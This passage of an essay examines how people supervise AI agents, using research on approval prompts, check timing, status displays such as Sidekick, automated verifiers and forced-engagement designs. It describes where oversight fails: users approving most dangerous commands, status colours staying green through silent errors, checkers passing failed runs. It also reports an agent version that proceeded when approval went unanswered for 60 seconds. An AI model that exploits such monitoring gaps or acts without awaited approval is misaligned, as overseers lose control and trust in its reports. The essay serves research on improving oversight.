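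The 13.6 per cent is a poor estimate of how a particular user would do. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so a dangerous command threatened none of their own files or projects. Some may have assumed that nothing could go badly wrong, and they had little to gain from holding up the work. A developer with a real database at risk would probably refuse more often. But people tend to take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, and these commands were easier to recognise as harmful than a polite question based on the wrong sales figure.

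Low stakes are a weaker explanation for the fall from 17 to 5 per cent, because the stakes were just as low at the start of the session. Growing fatigue is a plausible cause. It is also possible that the testers who got through more than 50 prompts had been clicking fastest all along.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to make the reviewer the default for most subscribers. The programmer Simon Willison accepted that constant approvals don't keep people safe. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he pointed out that the reviewer still let 11 per cent of the commands through. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about attacks that hide instructions in what an agent reads.

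Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, although its testers approved six out of seven dangerous commands. The advice makes sense if people examine a few important actions much more carefully than dozens of routine ones, but the experiment did not test this.

### Refusing an action and refusing a plan

Claude Code can also show its user a plan for the whole job before it starts. According to Anthropic, users reject 39 per cent of these plans but only 3 per cent of requests to take a single action. The company takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely, which is plausible because a plan arrives before the user has turned to other work, and one plan usually covers many actions. Plans also concern choices that people want to make. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000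 sessions, estimated that users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it.

However, the gap could arise even if people take no extra care over plans. A plan contains many choices, and a person can reject it over any one of them. Someone with a 3 per cent chance of objecting to each choice, independently of the others, would reject about 39 per cent of plans with 16 choices. People may also reject a plan because they have changed their minds or want more detail. Anthropic has tested how many planted bad commands users catch, but no one has done the same with plans.

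People may also accept an agent's choice of method too easily. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes an experiment in which 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with Claude Code, and the researchers chose at random which option the agent would favour. The analysts went with that option 86 per cent of the time. Because the choice was random, the quality of the option alone can't explain why they agreed so often. The decisions had more than one reasonable answer, so following the agent was not necessarily a mistake, but the result suggests that a person can approve a method without really choosing it.

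For the analyst, a plan is useful only if it shows whether the agent will use gross or net sales. A step such as "Use the gross sales column for each region" would let her object before the agent entered any figures, while she was still paying attention.

### Calculating when to check

Plans can't cover everything, so the agent may still need to stop partway. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) approach the timing of these stops as a way to save time. They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents. Seven were unhappy with checking only at the end, but checking every step seemed hardly better than doing the work by hand. When people found a wrong result, they usually read from the beginning to the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid everything from there.

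The model built on this pattern needs four inputs for each step: the probability that the agent gets it right, and the times needed to confirm the work so far, to inspect the step when looking for an error, and to redo it. Its objective is to minimise the expected time until the whole job is correct. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i and will next check after step j. Leaving out the time to explain a correction, which doesn't affect where the checks should go, the expected time from there is

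T(i, j) = confirm + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [inspect steps i+1 to m + redo steps m to j + V(m − 1)].

The sum covers every step m where the first error could have occurred. V(j) is the expected time remaining after step j if all later checks are in the best places. The calculation starts from the last step, which always has a check, and works backwards, choosing for each i the j that gives the smallest total.

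Suppose the analyst's job has two steps. In the first, the agent gathers the sales figures, and in the second, it calculates growth and writes to the managers. It gets each step right 80 per cent of the time and takes 120 seconds per step. The analyst needs 20 seconds to confirm the work and, when she is looking for an error, 10 seconds to inspect each step. For now, she has nothing else to do.

Once she has verified the first step, the expected time for the second is (20 + 0.2 × 130) / 0.8, or 57.5 seconds. The 130 seconds are for inspecting and redoing the step. Dividing by 0.8 allows for the agent getting it wrong again. The two possible schedules then compare as follows:

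- **Checking after each step:** (20 + 0.8 × 57.5 + 0.2 × 130) / 0.8 = 115 seconds.
- **Checking only at the end:** (20 + 0.2 × 250 + 0.16 × 197.5) / 0.8 = 127 seconds.

The extra check saves 12 seconds, because an error in the first step no longer forces the agent to redo both.

But the analyst is busy writing, so the time she loses when the agent redoes a step falls from 120 seconds to zero. Each check now takes 40 seconds of her time, including the 20 she needs to get back to her paragraph.

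| | Check after each step | Check only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| She waits for the agent | 115 seconds | 127 seconds |
| She writes while it works | 105 seconds | 67 seconds |

If time is all that matters, a person with other work should check on the agent less often than someone with none, because interruptions take more of her time and the agent's delays take less.

If the second step sends a message, time isn't all that matters. When she checks only at the end, the agent goes on to the second step with a wrong figure an average of 0.25 times per report, counting repeat attempts. Checking earlier takes her 38 seconds longer, so it is worthwhile if each misleading message would take her more than 38 / 0.25, or 152, seconds to deal with. Explaining to the northern manager that there had been no growth would surely take longer than that. Zhou and colleagues recognise that their model counts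 only time and suggest that future versions require a check before any high-stakes action, however reliable the agent is.

### Testing the timetable

Zhou and colleagues tested their timetable on 48 people from a university community. Participants supervised a simulated agent that filled a shopping basket, edited images or played a cooking game, in jobs of 8 to 16 steps. Each person did every kind of job twice, once with the model's intermediate checks and once with a single check at the end.

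Intermediate checks cut the average completion time by 13.54 per cent, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 39 of the 48 participants (81 per cent) preferred them. Nearly all the benefit came in jobs with an error near the beginning, where the checks saved about 29 per cent of the time. They saved about 2 per cent when the error came in the middle and added 4.5 per cent when it came late. Each intermediate check was also 38 per cent quicker on average than the single check at the end, since people had only the latest steps to consider.

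The comparison probably overstates the benefit of intermediate checks, because every job in it contained an error. At the success rates the researchers gave the model, about a third of jobs would have had none, and extra checks would only have slowed those down. Participants also had nothing else to do while the agent ran, although an analyst could have spent that time, 78 per cent of the total, writing. With no other work to interrupt, most participants (77 per cent) disagreed that the checks disrupted their flow.

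The model also depends on people recognising a wrong result when they look at it. In the first study, the eight participants were doing nothing but supervising, yet five of 40 trials ended with the participant failing to identify an existing error. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people failed to recognise more than half of the silent errors. A missed error does extra harm in this scheme because everything before a passed check counts as correct. If the analyst confirms the sales figures without thinking of returns, she will start any later search for an error after the step that caused it.

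The model places fewer checks when the agent is more reliable. In a simulated job of 16 steps, it placed checks after almost every step when the agent's success rate per step was 70 per cent or lower. At 99 per cent, it kept only the final check. Even at that rate, the agent would make a mistake in about 15 per cent of such jobs, and the user would have to find it in the finished work.

The model puts more checks around riskier steps. To use this, the analyst would have to know which steps are risky. Past corrections could help estimate the risk, but an error that nobody caught counts as a success.

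### Choosing the moment to interrupt

The model can place a check after the second step, but the analyst may be mid-sentence when the agent reaches it. *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (McFarlane, 2002) distinguishes four ways to interrupt someone. With an immediate interruption, the prompt covers her paragraph until she answers it. With a negotiated one, the agent signals that it has a question and she decides when to deal with it. A scheduled interruption comes at a set time, perhaps every 15 minutes. A mediated one goes through another program, which might hold the question until she reaches a natural break.

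McFarlane compared the four methods of interruption in an experiment where a matching task interrupted 36 people playing a computer game. Negotiation worked best overall. Immediate interruption was best only when small differences in response time were critical.

Approval prompts can usually wait, because the agent hasn't acted yet. The question to the northern manager does no harm while it is unsent. The agent may be idle in the meantime, but the analyst often loses more from the interruption than from the delay. But an alert that the agent is already deleting files should interrupt her at once.

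People also respond worse to badly timed prompts. Jenkins and colleagues scanned people's brains while they responded to permission warnings that appeared alone, during a memory task, or immediately after it. When a warning interrupted the task, there was much less activity in a region involved in remembering facts, and the size of the drop predicted how often people disregarded the warnings. When the warning came immediately after the task, activity was about the same as when the warning appeared alone. In a second experiment, this time online, they reduced the problem by showing a browser warning at less busy moments. BYU Marriott's *Why We Disregard Security Warnings* gives examples of good moments, such as just after a video ends or while a page is loading. For the analyst, a good moment might be the end of a paragraph.

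Collecting prompts would save her time as well. If the agent held its 60 requests and presented them in four batches, she would still spend five seconds on each request but would only need to find her place in the report four times. The total would fall from 25 minutes to just over six. This works only if the agent can do something useful while it waits. A list of 15 requests with one button to approve them all would also encourage her to skip the reading. Mediation has a different drawback, McFarlane notes, because someone has to supervise the mediator.

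Asking for approval protects the user only if the agent waits for an answer. *Claude Code* (Alders, 2026) describes a version of the program, released on 1 July 2026, that let the agent continue if its question went unanswered for 60 seconds. A user watching the screen could answer in time, but if an analyst took a minute to finish her paragraph, the agent would continue without her answer and she would not know.

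### What experienced users do

People who use agents a lot tend to stop approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users of Claude Code, with fewer than 50 sessions, let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

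Anthropic suggests that experienced users have shifted from approving actions in advance to stepping in when something goes wrong, but The Decoder concluded from the same figures that these users don't intervene much more often. The rise in interventions could also have other explanations, some of which Anthropic mentions. Experienced users may take on harder jobs that need more input. Users who have turned off approval prompts also have to interrupt the agent to stop an action they dislike, while a new user can refuse it at the prompt.

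Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections, at 32 per cent. Another 17 per cent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some people stopped it because they had all the help they needed. If the same proportions hold for experienced users, they step in with context or a correction in about 3 per cent of turns, which happens to match the refusal rate for single actions. Neither figure measures how many errors they missed. Most of these users were also writing software, which they can often test by running it, but the analyst can't test a sales report that way.

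Anthropic argues against rules requiring people to approve every action, because they add friction without necessarily making agents safer. The experiment with the testers supports this argument. But watching and interrupting may not work better for someone who is busy, since they can only interrupt if they are watching.

The agent can also decide when to ask. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Such questions help a busy user because they can point out a choice she didn't know she had left open. The analyst could have answered "Gross or net?" in two seconds. But her agent found a column labelled "sales" and had no apparent reason to ask. She would do better to require one approval prompt before the agent sends any message, and to have the prompt show where each figure came from.

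## Status displays and summaries for a busy user

An approval prompt protects the northern manager from a misleading message, but between prompts the analyst still has to leave the paragraph she is writing to see what the agent is doing. *Sidekick* surveyed 15 users of generative AI and found that 12 turned to other work during long tasks. Some kept switching windows to check on the AI. One said, "I would constantly check the progress because I don't want to lose my flow."

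A status display puts a short account of the agent's work where the user can see it without changing windows. In the earlier example, looking every 30 seconds left the analyst no time to write. If she could read a line at the edge of the screen in two seconds and keep her place, looking just as often would take about 7 per cent of her time. Even a two-second look may interrupt her train of thought, though. The display also has to show something that would make her suspicious if the work were wrong, and "Filled in five regions" would not.

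### Signals at the edge of the screen

*Calm Agent* (Jin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) proposes an interface for people who give an agent a few seconds of attention at a time. In Orvlet, its desktop prototype, each running job shrinks to a small pill at the edge of the screen with a label, a status and one main button. The pill turns semi-transparent after three seconds without activity, and pointing at it opens a card with more detail. If the agent needs information, its question stays at the edge until the user reads or dismisses it. The cursor doesn't move, so the user can keep typing.

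Jin and colleagues have not tested Orvlet on users, and their examples are simple: background music, a clock for two time zones, a comparison of share prices. But they draw on SEEV, a useful model of where people look, named after its four factors: salience, effort, expectancy and value. People look at things that stand out, take little effort to see, often show something new and matter to the task. A pill at the edge of the screen reduces the effort, and a change of colour makes a problem stand out. But if the pill looks the same every time the analyst glances at it, she may come to expect nothing new there and look less often.

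### How Sidekick works

Sidekick, presented at the UIST conference in November 2026, is a layer of software between a person and an agent that operates a computer. While the agent runs in the background, a small window stays on top of the user's other work and shows a one-sentence summary, a thumbnail of the agent's screen and a colour.

The window's colour depends on a second AI model, which compares screenshots from before and after each of the agent's actions. It judges whether the new screen matches what the user asked for or what the agent was trying to do at that point. Most failed actions either change nothing or lead to the wrong place. Sidekick counts consecutive failures and turns the window from green to yellow at the fourth, orange at the seventh and red at the ninth. At red, it also pauses the agent and hands the job back to the user. The designers chose these thresholds from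 the errors they saw during development. Waiting for several failures gives the agent a chance to recover from small slips by itself.

When the user returns to the agent's window, the agent waits while Sidekick replays what happened. A voice summarises the completed steps as the matching screenshots appear, and colours on the screen then distinguish recent changes from older ones. The replay is meant to make it easier to regain context, since the user doesn't have to piece the job together from a long chat log.

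### Arithmetic with an agent in the background

Thirty people tested Sidekick in eight-minute sessions. Their primary task was two-digit arithmetic. Meanwhile, an agent copied students' marks from a reference table into a spreadsheet with three columns of 16 entries. The researchers had instructed it to fill each column and then introduce two random errors.

Each participant worked under four conditions. In the first, they did both jobs by hand. In the second, they had the agent and an ordinary chat window showing its messages. The third added a small window at the edge of the screen with a text summary and a colour that never changed. In the fourth, they used Sidekick. Participants gained one point for each correct sum and lost one for each wrong sum. They gained three points for each correct spreadsheet entry and lost 12 for each wrong entry.

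| | Alone | Agent with chat | Agent with chat and edge text | Agent with Sidekick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total score | 115 | 148 | 139 | 162 |
| Spreadsheet score | – | 79 | 69 | 98 |
| Spreadsheet errors | – | 2.51 | 2.32 | 1.31 |
| Seconds per look at the agent | – | 12.8 | 10.5 | 8.6 |

People scored significantly higher with Sidekick than alone or with the edge text, but its 14-point lead over plain chat was not significant (p = 0.079). Chat also beat working alone, but the edge text did not do so significantly. The evidence for Sidekick is stronger on the spreadsheet, where people had significantly fewer errors and higher scores with it than with chat or the edge text. The three displays did not differ significantly in arithmetic scores, the number of switches to the agent, or the time spent on each look.

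Sidekick's 20-point gain over chat on the spreadsheet appears to have come mostly from fewer wrong entries. The averages imply that about 39 of the 48 cells were filled with either Sidekick or chat, compared with only about 35 with the edge text. Sidekick users had 1.2 fewer wrong entries than chat users on average, and a right entry scored 15 points more than a wrong one, which accounts for about 18 of the 20 points.

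The penalty for one uncorrected entry therefore equalled the reward for 15 sums. The researchers set it this high because people in pilot tests overlooked errors when it was lower. Participants also saw their scores after each session. The analyst has no score to remind her that checking is worthwhile, so the same display might help her less.

Twenty-one participants said the colours showed them the agent's state and helped them step in. But the colours probably did little to expose the planted errors. Two wrong marks in a column would not normally produce four failed actions in a row, and the agent had entered them on purpose, so the screen matched what it was trying to do. The colours would have been more useful when the agent got stuck. The replay and the markers on recently changed cells are more likely to explain the lower error count, because they directed people to particular entries.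 One participant said, "I usually check the cell it just finished." The experiment tested all these features together, so it can't separate their effects.

### When nothing changes

One participant said the unchanging colour of the edge text "made it seem everything was fine". The colour would have looked the same whatever the agent did, so it didn't show whether anything was wrong. The sentences beside it contained information, but reading them interfered with the arithmetic. Another participant found it "impossible to do the calculation and see the text at the same time".

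Sidekick's green is more persuasive because it sometimes turns yellow. A user who has seen it change will reasonably take a steady green as a good sign. It does suggest that the agent isn't stuck, but it is very weak evidence that the agent hasn't made a silent error. The analyst's agent meant to enter 1.2 million, and that figure appeared in the right cell. The second model would detect no mismatch, so the window would stay green all afternoon.

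A participant who preferred plain chat said Sidekick had "too many things going on" and asked for a simple colour cue on demand. That would be calmer, but a colour alone would have helped even less with the wrong marks.

### Waits too short to use

Sidekick assumes that the user has other work to do while the agent runs. Many runs last only a minute or two, which is barely long enough to start that work. If the analyst needs 20 seconds to get back into the paragraph she was writing, a 75-second wait leaves her 55 seconds to write before she has to check the agent again.

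Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 daily users of agents about these "micro-waits". One said a run might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". Ten often watched the agent and occasionally caught a mistake, such as a search in the wrong folder, but they mostly found its record hard to follow. Eleven said they switched to other work, and seven to their phones or social media. Pu and colleagues tried to predict the length of each wait with a model, but the predictions were too inaccurate to use.

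They then built Sidecar, a chat panel beside the agent's chat in the same browser tab. It uses the conversation, the agent's visible reasoning and the work so far to produce two kinds of short note. Decision notes cover choices that the user's instructions left open, such as the formula an agent used to work out how many dishes a party needs. The other notes suggest ideas to explore. The user can ask questions or draft the next instruction in the panel, but the panel can't alter the agent's work, and nothing reaches the agent until the user sends it.

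Sixteen people tried Sidecar while making short promotional videos or small web tools. Each did one task with it and one without. The median wait was 72 seconds with Sidecar and 76 without. People left the agent's tab in 7 of 63 waits with Sidecar and 26 of 56 without. The share of waiting time spent on other browser tabs fell from 35 to 13 per cent. On a seven-point scale, the median rating for drifting attention fell from 6 to 3, and the rating for progress made during the wait rose from 2 to 5.

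The panel also raised the rated mental demand of waiting from 2.5 to 5, partly because people had to interpret the notes and relate them to what the agent was doing. One participant said that thinking one step ahead was comfortable, but new notes kept arriving and created a "loop of thinking ahead on the step that you're thinking ahead on".

Sidecar's effect on oversight is less clear. The median rating for understanding what the agent was doing rose from 4.5 to 5, and the rating for noticing choices that people had not asked for rose from 5 to 6, but neither change was statistically significant. Six of the 16 participants described discovering an unwanted decision while the agent was still working. With so few participants, the test could have missed a modest improvement. It also had no planted errors, so it measured whether people felt they noticed more, not how much they missed.

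### The report in the other tab

Sidekick is meant to keep the analyst writing until the agent needs her, while Sidecar encourages her to spend the wait on the agent's job. In the Sidecar test, time on other tabs mostly indicated distraction, because the agent's task was the only one people had to finish. But the analyst's report is in another tab. If Sidecar had the same effect on her, her time there during a 75-second wait would fall from about 26 seconds to 10, so she might write less even if she felt more focused.

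Sidecar suits someone whose primary task is working on what the agent is making. The web designers in the test were waiting for a prototype they would later revise, so thinking about its next feature was useful work. The analyst can make better use of a short wait by writing or doing nothing.

But Sidecar's decision notes come closer than Sidekick's colours to what she needs to know. She could see the problem from a one-line note such as "Used gross sales; your instructions did not specify gross or net", without having to think of returns herself. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a specification that similarly listed an agent's assumptions.

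Such a note could appear in a window like Sidekick's while the analyst writes. Nobody has tested this combination with a separate primary task. Sidecar produced 54 decision notes over 63 waits, and an analyst who received one every minute or so would soon stop reading them. The notes would also have to cover choices she cares about. One designer in the Sidecar test wanted to know about spacing and fonts but received notes about an algorithm, which she was happy to leave to the agent. Similarly, the analyst would want to know which sales column the agent chose, not how it wrote its formulas.

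### When the status is wrong

During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape as steam. According to the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, control room instruments indicated that the valve was closed, and the staff did not realise they were losing coolant. IChemE, a professional body for chemical engineers, lists the lack of a valve position indicator among the root causes. A command to close a valve is not adequate evidence that the valve has closed.

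An agent's progress message can mislead in the same way if it records what the agent tried to do. Screenshots are better evidence because they show a result. However, *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an edit can appear on the screen without having been saved, and an operation can fail without a visible warning. The paper tested a model that judged finished runs in a single pass from the observations it received. The model judged 15 per cent of the failed runs successful on phone tasks, 28 per cent on desktop tasks and 25 per cent in scientific software. Sidekick compares two screens rather than judging a whole run, so its error rate could be higher or lower.

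How far a user can trust a "done" message also depends on how often the agent fails. In the scientific software, only 43 per cent of the runs that the model passed had succeeded. The published rates imply that the agent failed about three-quarters of the time there. If an agent succeeded four times in five and the error rates stayed the same, about 91 per cent of the model's passes would be correct.

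Sidekick's rule of counting consecutive failures makes missed ones more costly, because a single miss resets the count. Suppose the agent is stuck, every action fails, and the second model spots each failure with probability q, independently of the others. The average number of actions before it has spotted k failures in a row is

(1 − qᵏ) / [(1 − q)qᵏ].

| Chance of spotting each failure | Actions until yellow | Actions until orange | Actions until red and the pause |
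|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| 95% | 5 | 9 | 12 |
| 90% | 5 | 11 | 16 |
| 75% | 9 | 26 | 49 |

At 75 per cent, the agent would fail 49 times on average before Sidekick paused it. Real misses are unlikely to be independent, because a model that misreads a screen once may misread it every time. The window could then stay green indefinitely.

Waiting for several failures makes false alarms rare. If the model wrongly failed one good action in ten, the chance of four such errors in a row would be one in 10,000. An experiment in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) suggests that this is useful. In it, 32 students tracked a target with a joystick while monitoring a gauge that was hard to read. One group had an alarm that caught all 40 gauge failures but also sounded 32 false alarms. Another group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32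 of the 40 failures.

People distinguished failures from normal readings less accurately when the alarm gave false alarms than when it missed failures. False alarms also reduced what Dixon and colleagues call reliance, or trusting the alarm's silence enough to attend to other work. People who had false alarms tracked the target worse than people with a perfect alarm, even while the alarm was quiet, apparently because they kept checking the gauge.

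The group whose alarm missed most failures caught about 95 per cent of those themselves. They knew from the start that the alarm would miss some, so its silence did not reassure them. A status display is more dangerous when people believe it because it is often right, but don't know what it leaves out.

One remedy, recommended by Jin and colleagues, is to show that a job's status is uncertain whenever the agent can't establish it. VeriCUA can inspect saved files and databases as well as the screen to verify the agent's claim that it has finished, and it can also give no verdict. It wrongly passed only 8, 14 and 5 per cent of failed runs in the three settings, but gave no verdict on between 18 and 30 per cent of all runs. A display could show those runs in grey as "not confirmed", so that the user would know where to look first. But if a quarter of her jobs were grey and most turned out to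 be fine, she might start to ignore grey too.

Automated checkers of agents' work are improving. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that two older checkers marked at least 22 and 45 per cent of failed web tasks as successful, while the paper's own checker did so for almost none. The new checker picks out the most relevant screenshots for each requirement of the task. It also ran on a newer model, which may explain part of the improvement.

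A more accurate checker would still pass the analyst's spreadsheet. Rosset and colleagues treat it as a fault when a checker adds requirements that the user never stated, because it then fails agents that did what the user asked. The analyst asked for "sales figures", and gross sales are sales figures. A checker that opened the saved file would find 1.2 million where the agent reported putting it. A status line such as "North: 1.2 million, from the gross sales column" would serve her better. It takes longer to read than a colour, but she can see from it that the figure is gross.

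## Making the user engage

The analyst can read "North: 1.2 million, from the gross sales column" and keep writing without thinking about what it means. Forced engagement is a design that makes the user think, answer or act before work can continue. An ordinary approval prompt also stops the work, but the user only has to say yes. If the software asked whether the 1.2 million includes returned goods, the analyst would have to find out or guess.

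The interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues suggested that people don't always notice when they have stopped checking, so they may need something external to make them engage. The main ways to force engagement address different failures.

| Form | What the user has to do | Failure it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Answering first | Give an answer before seeing the AI's | Adopting the AI's view without forming one |
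| Imposed delay | Wait before seeing or accepting the AI's answer | Accepting a first impression |
| Stating a reason | Write down why the work is acceptable | Approving out of habit |
| Question about the work | Say what the agent did or assumed | Accepting work without understanding it |
| Planted test errors | Find mistakes that someone inserted on purpose | Giving up looking because errors are rare |
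| Attention alarm | Look back when software detects inattention | Not looking at all |

### Answering before the AI does

Cognitive forcing designs interrupt a quick judgement at the moment of decision. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions, and a quarter of the time it picked the wrong ingredient to remove.

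Some participants had no AI. Others saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one version also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. One forcing design made people click a button to see the suggestion, another had them make their own choice first and then revise it, and the third made them wait 30 seconds. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the table combines them. The table covers only the choice of which ingredient to remove.

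| | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When people were forced to engage, the share who got the answer right despite bad advice more than tripled. But they still did much worse on those questions than people who had no advice.

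Forcing also left overall accuracy almost unchanged, so it probably did some harm when the AI was right. The averages imply that accuracy on those questions fell from about 72 to 67 per cent. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2022) also notes that forcing made people rely less on correct advice. On these rough figures, forcing would lower overall accuracy if the AI were wrong less than about one time in five. It could still be worthwhile for the analyst, because sending a false figure to the northern manager does more harm than querying a correct one.

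Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate suggestions (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). They did not find the task harder, and the slight drops in their trust in the AI and willingness to use it were not statistically significant. People who rated their trust and willingness higher tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a company that chose a design by its ratings might pick one that leaves people more exposed to bad advice.

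The benefit also depended on how much people enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share who got both choices right from 2 to 11 per cent among people high in this trait. Among people low in it, the rise from 3 to 6 per cent was not significant. The two groups gained about equally on the first choice alone, so the difference appeared only in the harder combined decision.

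Forcing users to engage does not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-participant study of psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations.

### Explaining only part of the answer

A milder way to make people think is to give them part of an explanation and let them work out the rest. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025), 264 people looked for the shortest route through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. An AI suggested answers with a full explanation, a partial one or none. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with a partial explanation than with none, but they did better still with a full one.

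This seems to conflict with the earlier worry that explanations merely make people more trusting. The effect may depend on how easy the explanation is to check. According to *AI Watchdog*, a set of five studies with 731 people found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task. The source of the northern figure is easy to check, so the agent should give it to the analyst in full.

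Forcing people to think doesn't give them the knowledge they need to do it. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, reports that participants in the 2025 experiments engaged when they felt able to reason for themselves and otherwise relied on the AI. The analyst's new colleague, who has never compiled the figures, might also rely on the AI.

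### Questions about an agent's work

Those experiments used single suggestions, but an agent carries out a plan. In *I'm Not Reading All of That* (2026), four software engineers became less engaged as they worked with a coding agent. The paper proposes cognitive forcing as a remedy but does not test it.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, came closer to a test. They showed 214 people an AI's plan for each of five writing tasks and the draft it produced. Three of the plans contained an error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. After everyone had judged the work once, one group had to pick a step and say what the AI had assumed. Another had to pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both questions, and a fourth just clicked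 "Proceed". Everyone then judged the work again.

People who considered the AI's assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and people who answered the what-if question accepted it most often. That difference was significant, but neither group differed significantly from the people who had no question. The question about assumptions therefore seems preferable to the what-if question, but the experiment did not establish that either is better than none. Asking both questions brought no clear extra benefit, although people rated the pair more helpful than either question alone.

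The paper's own statistics also conflict. In a regression that adjusts for differences between people and tasks, people judged work less accurately with the assumptions question than with no question. But the same regression shows people judging faulty work more accurately than sound work, which is the opposite of the raw results, so the researchers may have coded the outcome backwards. If they did, the evidence for the assumptions question is stronger than the simple comparisons suggest.

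The question about assumptions suits the analyst's problem. Participants could choose from possible assumptions that a language model had written, so the options could help them notice something they had overlooked. The analyst's options might be gross and net sales.

Software can also write questions about finished work. *VibeJam* (2026) describes a platform for studying people who build websites with agents. A language model wrote 27 questions about what participants had built, and the researchers checked them all and found no factual errors. Participants scored 76 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing. They did better on which features the website had (88 per cent) than on which functions were in its code (63 per cent). But an accurate question may not help the user find a mistake. Asking the analyst how many regions the spreadsheet covers would make her open it without bringing her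 closer to the error.

### Planted errors

Airport security staff look for weapons that almost never appear. People find a smaller share of targets when 2 per cent of images contain one than when half do, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. A screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test. Under EU rules, screeners who miss too many of these images must retrain and pass an exam before they return to screening.

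Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested the principle with a search for letters instead of luggage screening in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. In one experiment, 81 people searched for a T or an O, each of which appeared on a tenth of the ordinary screens. Adding 50 screens with planted targets to 150 ordinary ones raised detection on the ordinary screens from 68.7 to 74.4 per cent, without increasing false alarms.

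Detection improved mainly for the letter that the researchers planted more often, rising from 70.5 to 78.9 per cent. The rise for the other letter, from 66.9 to 69.9 per cent, was not significant. In an earlier experiment, detection of a letter that they never planted did not improve. Eye tracking showed that people began by looking at shapes that resembled the letter they had been finding most often, which may explain the difference.

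Becker and colleagues also cite research that found higher detection rates at airports with threat image projection than at those without it. The two groups of airports may differ in other ways, and the performance data are classified.

Planted threats also have to look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 X-ray images with planted threats from their own airport. The screeners said about a third had a visible flaw or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Screeners at that airport caught 88 per cent of planted threats, but they may have caught some by noticing that the image was fake, so the figure could overstate how many real weapons they would find.

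Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an agent's work and treating missed ones as a sign that the user needs a break or retraining. This would show whether a user who approves everything is checking at all. But they warn that an employer could use the results to judge staff, and that people may learn to score well without overseeing the agent any better.

Planted errors are less likely to help the analyst find the wrong northern figure. If the software sometimes left a cell blank, she would get better at noticing blank cells. To prepare her for this mistake, the software would have to swap net sales for gross, and anyone who knew to plant that error could have software check for it in every report. Becker and colleagues leave open whether varied examples of a broad category of error would help people find new errors of that kind.

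She also compiles only one report every three months, while a quarter of the screens in the letter experiment were planted. If she missed a planted figure, the software would have to restore the correct one before she or the agent used it.

### Eyes on the road

Many cars that steer themselves but still need supervision warn drivers who look away or let go of the wheel. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) tested the effects of such reminders. On a test track, 106 drivers supervised highly reliable automation for about 30 minutes. Then the car in front pulled out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a rubbish bag, and the driver had to act.

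The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28 per cent) still crashed while looking at the object. Explicit instructions about the system's limits and the driver's responsibility did not prevent the crashes either. The researchers concluded that these drivers had seen the object but had not understood that they needed to act, apparently because they expected the car to deal with it.

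An agent's software could easily check whether the analyst has opened the spreadsheet in the last ten minutes and sound an alarm if she hasn't. The alarm could help her notice when the agent has visibly stopped, but she could avoid it by glancing at the spreadsheet, even if she took nothing in.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest subtler signals, such as whether people spend less time on reviews while still approving everything, or stop asking for evidence when the stakes rise. These signals are better evidence of engagement than eye position is, but an expert may also review quickly because she knows where to look.

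### Where to put the friction

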